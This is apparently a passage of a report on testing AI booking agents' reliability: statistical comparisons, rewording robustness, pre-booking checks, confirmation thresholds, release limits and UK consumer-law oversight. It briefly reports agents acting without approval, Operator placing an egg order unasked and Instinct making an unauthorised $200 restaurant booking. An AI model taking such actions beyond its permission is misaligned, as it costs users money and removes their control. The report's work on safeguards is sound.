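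The choice of tasks can also change which agent scores higher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost level across all 507 tasks, at 66.5% and 65.4%, but GPT-5.4 led by 68.1% to 50.0% on the booking tasks, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends an analysis that separates an agent's general advantage from its advantage on particular tasks. Someone choosing a restaurant-booking agent should look at booking results before overall scores.

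Giving both agents the same tasks makes a comparison more sensitive. Suppose that, out of 120 tasks with one run each, agent A alone completes 15, agent B alone completes 5, and the agents get the same result on the other 100. If both completed 65 of those 100, their scores are 67% and 58%, which would not be a convincing difference if they had done different tasks. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use for comparisons of this kind, looks only at the 20 tasks where the results differ:

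χ² = (15 − 5)² ÷ (15 + 5) = 5

This is above 3.84, the usual threshold for a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the tester has reasonable evidence that A is better on tasks like these.

### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, measure reliability separately from average accuracy. They divide it into four dimensions, taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

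| Dimension | What it would mean for a booking agent | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same request gets the same result each time | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Rewording, tool failures and changed data formats do little harm | Five rewordings, injected faults and altered formats |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence matches its success | The agent rated its confidence after each task |
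| Safety | The agent rarely breaks rules, and does little harm when it does | A judge model looked for violations |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks were 165 research questions from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

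Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their real success rates. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can do a task in more ways.

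Their measure of consistency has to be read together with accuracy, because an agent that books the wrong Friday every time is perfectly consistent. For a task with success rate *p*, the measure is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall score also rewards agents for taking similar steps and using similar amounts of computing on each run, which shouldn't matter to a diner.

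Results on Sierra's bank tasks are more encouraging. Between March and May 2026, the best model's average success rate rose by about half, from 25.5% to 37.4%, while its rate of success in all four attempts more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency by dividing the all-four rate by the average rate, and by that measure the best model rose from 0.36 to 0.55. But this ratio tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task has a ratio of 0.22 over four attempts, and one that succeeds 90% of the time has a ratio of 0.73.

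There is good reason to measure repeated success directly, because two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can fail in very different ways, as the three agents with 95% success do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never failed would be perfectly reliable, but point out that no current model is close to perfect on realistic tasks. The evidence that reliability in general has stalled is weaker, because it comes from two benchmarks, one harness for each, and a score that includes more than getting the right result.

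### Rewording the same request

Repeating the same request many times can't show whether the agent depends on its exact wording. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that can book a flight for "Friday morning" but searches for the wrong date when a colleague writes "Friday AM". They measure this sensitivity by dividing the success rate on reworded requests by the success rate on the originals and capping the result at 1.

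Across their 15 models, rewording separated good models from bad ones more clearly than tool failures did. Most models still performed well with injected faults, but many did worse when the wording changed. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an online table of 13 agents, lists ratios from 0.74 to 1.00. The agent with 0.74 completed 42% of the original tasks, which implies about 31% after rewording. Another agent had a ratio of 1.00 but completed 32% of the originals, so an agent with a high ratio can still fail most tasks. With 26 tasks, small differences between ratios mean little.

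For the fully specified request at Luigi's, a tester could use these versions:

- "Luigi's on Mill Road, Friday 11 December, 7.30 p.m., four people"
- "Can you get the four of us into Luigi's, the Mill Road one, at 19:30 on Friday the 11th of December?"
- "dinner fri 11 dec luigis mill rd 730pm x4"

Each rewording of a request must keep the same meaning. "11/12" can't replace "11 December", because an American may read it as 12 November. People who haven't seen the agent's results should check the rewordings before the test, as they would check an ambiguous request.

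The tester should then run every version several times, including the original. With only one run per version, a failure may be ordinary variation between runs. The results should list the success rate for each version, since an average could hide one common phrasing that nearly always fails. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench that varies the simulated customer's persona as well.

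Inconsistent results may also come from a vague request. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote task instructions to make the conditions for success explicit, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent that books 11 December in some runs and 18 December in others may be interpreting "next Friday" differently from run to run.

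Changes to the page matter as well as changes to the request. When the same researchers kept the tasks the same but made cosmetic changes to the screen in two of the three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 61% to 56%. A replica booking site could therefore include a few colour schemes or layouts.

### Laboratory rates and real bookings

Repeating a test makes the estimated success rate more precise, but the estimate still applies only to the mix of requests in the test. Suppose an agent gets 99% of fully specified requests right and 80% of ambiguous ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a success rate of 89.5%. If nine in ten real requests are fully specified, the success rate for users will be 97.1%.

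Li, Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic requests don't reproduce the mix that any particular company receives. Their simulated user also always cooperates and isn't designed to misremember facts or change its goal. Real customers do both, so the published success rates may be too high for them. But the rates may be too low for people who mostly want simple bookings, since some of the benchmark's booking tasks need as many as 19 actions.

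Testers can reduce the problem by publishing a separate failure rate for each kind of request. Anyone who knows how often users make each kind of request can then calculate a weighted average. At present, only the companies that run the agents are likely to know this, and there are no industry figures to use instead.

A company could measure the real error rate by drawing a random sample of bookings, with users' permission, and comparing each original request with the restaurant's record. If 8 of 400 bookings were wrong, the error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 3.9%. The sample should include attempts that ended without a booking. The company should also record each reservation as it stood when the agent first stopped, because some users, like Tuohy, later correct the errors.

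Field data has biases of its own. People may trust an agent only with easy bookings, and those who have had a bad experience may stop using it, which would lower the measured error rate over time even if the agent hadn't changed. A company also can't repeat the same booking 20 times at a real restaurant to find out whether an error was a fluke.

Laboratory tests can do that, and they can use real requests. The company can remove personal details from a sample of requests, rebuild the situations on a replica site and run each one repeatedly. It should draw a new sample from time to time, because users' requests change as they learn what the agent can do. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals, since an agent's reliability can fall when the websites and tools it uses change.

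## Checking a booking before it is final and deciding whether the agent is ready

An agent that makes some errors may still be fit for release if checks catch them while they are easy to fix. Before the agent commits to a booking, it can restate the details for the user to approve (a read-back), and a program can compare each value on the form with the request (a field comparison). Afterward, the agent can open the reservation page to see what the service recorded, and the user can read the venue's confirmation message.

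No single check catches every error:

| Error | Read-back | Field comparison | Reservation page | Venue's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes "Friday" to mean the 18th instead of the 11th | If the user notices | Only if the program has the right date from elsewhere | Not if the agent relies on its own reading | If the user notices |
| A click selects the wrong day | Only if the details come from the page | Yes | Yes | If the user notices |
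| The agent never presses the last button | No | No | Yes | If the user notices that none arrived |
| The agent books twice after a timeout | No | No | Yes | If the user notices two |
| The host writes the name on the wrong day | No | No | A paper diary has no such page | Only if the host sends it from the diary |

A misread request is hard to catch when an agent checks its own work. If the agent misreads the date as the 18th and books the 18th, the booking will match its reading of the request. The check needs a record of the request that doesn't depend on that reading. For instance, the user could confirm the date, branch and party size at the start, and the program could then lock those values.

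### A reservation checklist

*Work2Skill* (2026) contains a detailed checklist for restaurant bookings. In the paper's method, software records the screen, clicks and keystrokes while a person does a task once. A model turns the recording into a written procedure, called a skill, which the researchers add to the agent's instructions.

One skill covers TableFind, a reservation site in a benchmark called MyPCBench. The user wants a table for ten at Cotogna next Friday, with a note that it is for an after-party. Before confirming, the agent must look up three other restaurants in case Cotogna is full and save two as favourites. The skill includes these checks:

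| Stage | What the agent checks |
|---|---|
| Before searching | The calendar date that "next Friday" refers to |
| Search form | The date and party-size fields have changed to the chosen values |
| Results | The heading has the right date, time and party size, and the restaurant's name matches exactly |
| Restaurant page | The chosen time has a free table and isn't a waiting list; the note is in the special-requests box |
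| After visiting other pages | The date, time, party size and note are still right, since the site may have reset them |
| Confirmation box | Restaurant, date and time, party size and special requests all match; if one doesn't, cancel and correct it |
| My Reservations | The booking is there, marked "Confirmed", with the same details |

The skill also forbids the agent from accepting a different time unless the request allows it. But if the user gives no time, the agent keeps the site's default time, and it reads "next Friday" as the next matching weekday. An agent could therefore pass every check and still book a time or date the user didn't want. A tester who adapts the list should have the agent ask the user when the time is missing or the date is ambiguous. The list also needs checks for the branch, seating, charges and number of reservations.

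The researchers tested skills on 64 MyPCBench tasks, and then on 64 variants with changed details, such as a different destination and travel date for a flight. The table gives the number of tasks that each model completed in full:

| Model | Original tasks, no skill | With skill | Changed tasks, no skill | With skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 32 | 29 | 35 |
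| Qwen3.5-35B | 6 | 13 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The changed tasks are the better guide to new bookings, because each skill came from a recording of someone solving the original task. With skills, each model completed four to six more of the changed tasks, a gain of 6 to 9 percentage points. Even then, the best model completed only 55% of them.

These gains come from whole skills, which also explain how to do the job, so it is unknown how much the checks contribute. The Cotogna example doesn't isolate their effect either. GPT-5.5 made the right reservation whether its guidance came from Work2Skill or from either of two older methods. With the older methods it scored 55 out of 100 because it neither finished the work on the other restaurants nor checked that the booking was still there after a page refresh. To measure the effect of the checks, researchers would have to run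 the same skill with and without them.

### How many errors remain

If an agent gets a share *e* of its bookings wrong and a check catches a share *c* of those, the share still wrong is:

*e* × (1 − *c*)

If 5% of bookings are wrong and a check catches 80% of those errors, 1% of bookings remain wrong. In 1,000 bookings, the check would catch 40 of the 50 errors and miss 10.

Catching an error doesn't guarantee the user a table. If the agent corrects 30 of the 40 errors caught and gives up on the others, 980 users get the right booking, 10 get a wrong one and 10 get none. The check may also stop correct bookings. If it stops 2% of the 950 correct ones, 19 of its 59 alarms, about a third, are false.

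A second check would leave 0.5% of bookings wrong if it caught half of the remaining errors, but it may miss the same errors as the first check. Two programs that use the same misread date will both pass the booking. A user who overlooks the wrong date in a read-back may overlook it again in the restaurant's email.

A tester can estimate the catch rate by planting errors. On a replica site, the tester changes one value, such as the date from the 11th to the 12th, just before the agent commits the booking, and records whether the check stops it. If the check stops 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%, which would leave between 0.7% and 1.4% of bookings wrong. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, because a check that catches wrong party sizes may not catch wrong branches.

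### When the user approves the wrong booking

A read-back fails if the user approves it without reading it. It can also fail when the user does read it, as when Tuohy approved Alexa+'s offer of "Friday, July 31st" even though July 31st was a Thursday.

Software can catch that error without knowing what the user wants. It calculates the weekday from the date, compares it with the weekday in the message, and blocks the message if they differ. The agent can then ask whether the user wants Thursday 31 July or Friday 1 August. This check wouldn't catch a booking for Friday 18 December when the user wanted the 11th, because the weekday and date match.

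A read-back is also misleading if the agent writes it from memory. Suppose the agent means to select the 11th but the page registers the 12th. A message based on the agent's plan will give the 11th, and the user will approve a booking that the agent isn't about to make. The software should therefore take the details from the form or from the call it is about to send. For Rosa's, the message might be:

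"The booking would be for four people at Rosa's, 14 Park Street, on Friday 11 December 2026 at 19:00. I can't confirm an indoor table. Cancelling is free until 19:00 on Thursday, then costs $25 per person. Shall I book it?"

There is little evidence on how often people notice agents' errors. The closest measurement comes from Rosset and colleagues, whose human scorers changed some verdicts from success to failure after reading an automated verifier's reasoning. The scorers were looking for mistakes, whereas a user approving a restaurant booking may only want to finish it.

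Meta's executives worry that people who have to approve every small action will start approving by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). This concern is reasonable, but it is the executives' opinion, not a measurement. A company could test it by putting a wrong detail into some of the read-backs given to volunteers and comparing how many notice it on their first booking and on their twentieth.

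### Safeguards in Operator and Muse

OpenAI treated unintended mistakes as a separate risk when it launched Operator in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, its safety report on the agent, warns of mistakes that are hard to reverse and lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) sets out when the user should be involved:

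- Operator asks for approval before a significant action, such as submitting an order.
- The user takes over to log in, enter payment details or solve a CAPTCHA.
- Operator declines some sensitive tasks, such as banking transactions.
- The user supervises closely on sensitive sites, such as email.

Willison writes in *Introducing Operator*, a blog post about the launch, that the demonstration version of Operator often asked for confirmation. OpenAI warned that Operator had trouble managing calendars.

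OpenAI's *o3 CUA System Card*, which covers a later version of Operator, defines model mistakes as actions "misaligned with the user's intent". OpenAI repeated its earlier test of confirmations on that version. The test checks whether the agent asks for approval, so it can't show whether the user will notice a wrong date in the question. OpenAI expanded Operator's controls for its successor, ChatGPT agent, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

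The Washington Post's egg order went wrong because Operator never asked for approval. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a safeguard against unapproved actions, a second agent called Sentinel. It runs separately from Muse and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period.

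If a user has authorised Muse to book a restaurant, a reservation for the wrong Friday may still fall within that permission. A tester should therefore check such a system for both bookings that the user never authorised and authorised bookings with one wrong detail. Muse also keeps a record of its actions that the user can inspect, which could help a tester find out whether Sentinel asked for approval.

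### More confirmation or more autonomy

Asking the user to confirm a booking takes a few seconds of their attention and can prevent a ruined evening or a large fee. Instinct's unauthorised restaurant booking, for example, cost one user $200. Confirmation also lets the user correct a misinterpretation that no program would detect, such as booking the wrong branch of Luigi's.

The case for autonomy is that an agent that keeps asking questions may save the user no time, and a popular table may be gone before the user answers. Many reservations are free to cancel, so the agent can book the table and let the user review it afterwards. Meta follows a similar principle with Muse, which can do lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised but needs approval for more sensitive ones.

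A simple calculation helps to decide which bookings need approval. Asking is worthwhile when:

*e* × *d* × *L* > *i*

The agent should ask the user to check a booking when *e* × *d* × *L* > *i*, where *e* is the chance that the booking is wrong, *d* is the chance that the user will notice the error, *L* is the cost of the error, and *i* is the cost of the interruption. Suppose the interruption costs the user the equivalent of 50 cents, the agent gets 5% of bookings wrong, and users notice 80% of the errors. The agent should ask whenever an error would cost more than $12.50. If the agent gets only 1% of bookings wrong, the threshold rises to $62.50.

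The chance that a user notices a mistake probably depends on how often the agent asks. If frequent questions reduce it from 80% to 20%, asking is worthwhile for the agent with a 5% error rate only when a mistake would cost more than $50. This is a reason to save questions for bookings where a mistake would be expensive, but not to drop automatic field checks, which interrupt the user only when they find a problem.

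A company could start by requiring approval for every booking with a fee, a deposit or an uncertain detail. It could let the agent book a table without approval when cancellation is free and the user has given every detail, then send the confirmation at once. Users should be able to choose to approve every booking.

### Setting limits for release

A single success rate isn't enough for a release decision, because a company may accept many small errors but very few that leave people without a table. The limits below are only an example and apply to errors that remain after all the checks. The last column shows how many runs, all free of errors of that severity, are needed to support each limit with 95% confidence.

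| Severity | Example | Highest rate allowed | Runs needed with no such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A table 15 minutes outside the user's preferred range | 5% | 59 |
| Moderate | A wrong party size that the user can correct for free before the meal | 1% | 299 |
| Serious | A wrong date discovered at the door, or a charge the user didn't approve | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The company should set these limits before it sees the results. It helps to work out how many people each limit could affect. With 100,000 bookings a month, a limit of 0.1% allows 100 serious errors. If the company finds that unacceptable, it needs a lower limit and an even larger test.

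Few testers can do 3,000 realistic runs for every kind of request, so a company can instead make serious errors less likely by restricting what the agent may book. A first release could cover only tables that are free to cancel, need no deposit and are at least two days away. If cancellation is free until 24 hours beforehand, the user has at least a day to correct an error at no cost. For a table tonight, that period has already passed, so the agent needs approval before booking. Free cancellation doesn't help a user who never reads the confirmation, so the company should still compare the venue's message with the request automatically.

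The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators, has also suggested that companies could release agents' capabilities in stages and monitor them in real time, according to the law firm Wiggin.

The agent must also hand control back to the user in certain cases, whatever its average success rate:

- The booking service has no way to confirm a condition, such as an indoor table.
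- The field comparison finds a mismatch that the agent can't correct.
- The venue asks for a deposit or sets a cancellation fee that the user hasn't approved.
- The only available table falls outside the user's instructions, including a brief approved before a phone call.
- The agent still can't tell whether a booking exists after looking it up.

The message should state whether the user has a table at that moment. "You don't have a table at Rosa's yet" is harder to misunderstand than "I need your help with Rosa's", which is easy to ignore.

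### Who pays for a no-show

If an agent books the wrong night, the restaurant loses custom and may charge the user for not turning up. The company that runs the agent should decide before release who bears that cost. One reasonable policy follows what the records show:

| What happened | Who should pay |
|---|---|
| The user approved accurate details and didn't turn up | User |
| The booking differed from the details that the user approved | Agent's maker |
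| The read-back contradicted itself or left out the fee | Agent's maker |
| The agent booked without the required approval | Agent's maker |
| The restaurant confirmed one date and recorded another | Restaurant |

This is a suggested policy, not the law. Under it, Amazon would have paid if Tuohy had missed the Thursday table, because the offer contained an impossible date. The company must keep the request, the read-back, the approval and the venue's reply to settle disputes. It should also give the user a copy so that the company doesn't hold all the evidence about its own mistake.

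On 24 November 2026, the day Muse launched in the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), which enforces UK consumer protection law, said that existing consumer law applies to personal AI agents. Under the CMA's principles, a supplier must make people aware of the agent's risks and limitations when they sign up, and give them the right information at the right time while they use it. Users must be able to control the agent easily and understand how their choices will affect its actions.

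The terms must also match the marketing and contain no surprises about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong". This rules out hiding who is responsible in the small print, but it doesn't determine who pays a restaurant's fee.

The CMA discussed Muse with Meta for several weeks before the launch. According to the CMA, Meta then changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer for consumers, but the CMA did not say which clauses changed. The discussions are continuing. The CMA will review how Muse works in practice and has said it will act if it has concerns. It advises users to check the agent's permissions regularly and suggests that some may prefer to start slowly.

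The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is also monitoring Muse. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that will let the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback. Both regulators belong to the DRCF, which had already explained in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) how existing law applies to such agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what its members expect of companies that launch these agents.

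A business that uses an agent to deal with customers is responsible if the agent does something illegal, according to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Fines can reach 10% of global annual turnover, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). The fines are for breaking consumer law, so an honest booking error wouldn't necessarily lead to one, but misleading users about how often such errors happen could be more serious.

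### When to withdraw the agent

The CMA guidance advises businesses that use an agent for refunds to have someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's exchanges, and to correct problems quickly. A company can do the same with the random sample of bookings it uses to measure its real error rate.

The company should decide beforehand what result would make it suspend the agent. Suppose the limit for serious errors is 0.1% and reviewers find three in the first 500 bookings. If the true rate were 0.1%, they would find three or more only about 1.4% of the time, so the company has good reason to stop unsupervised bookings and look for the cause. It could still let the agent search for tables and fill in the form, with the user checking the details and submitting the booking.
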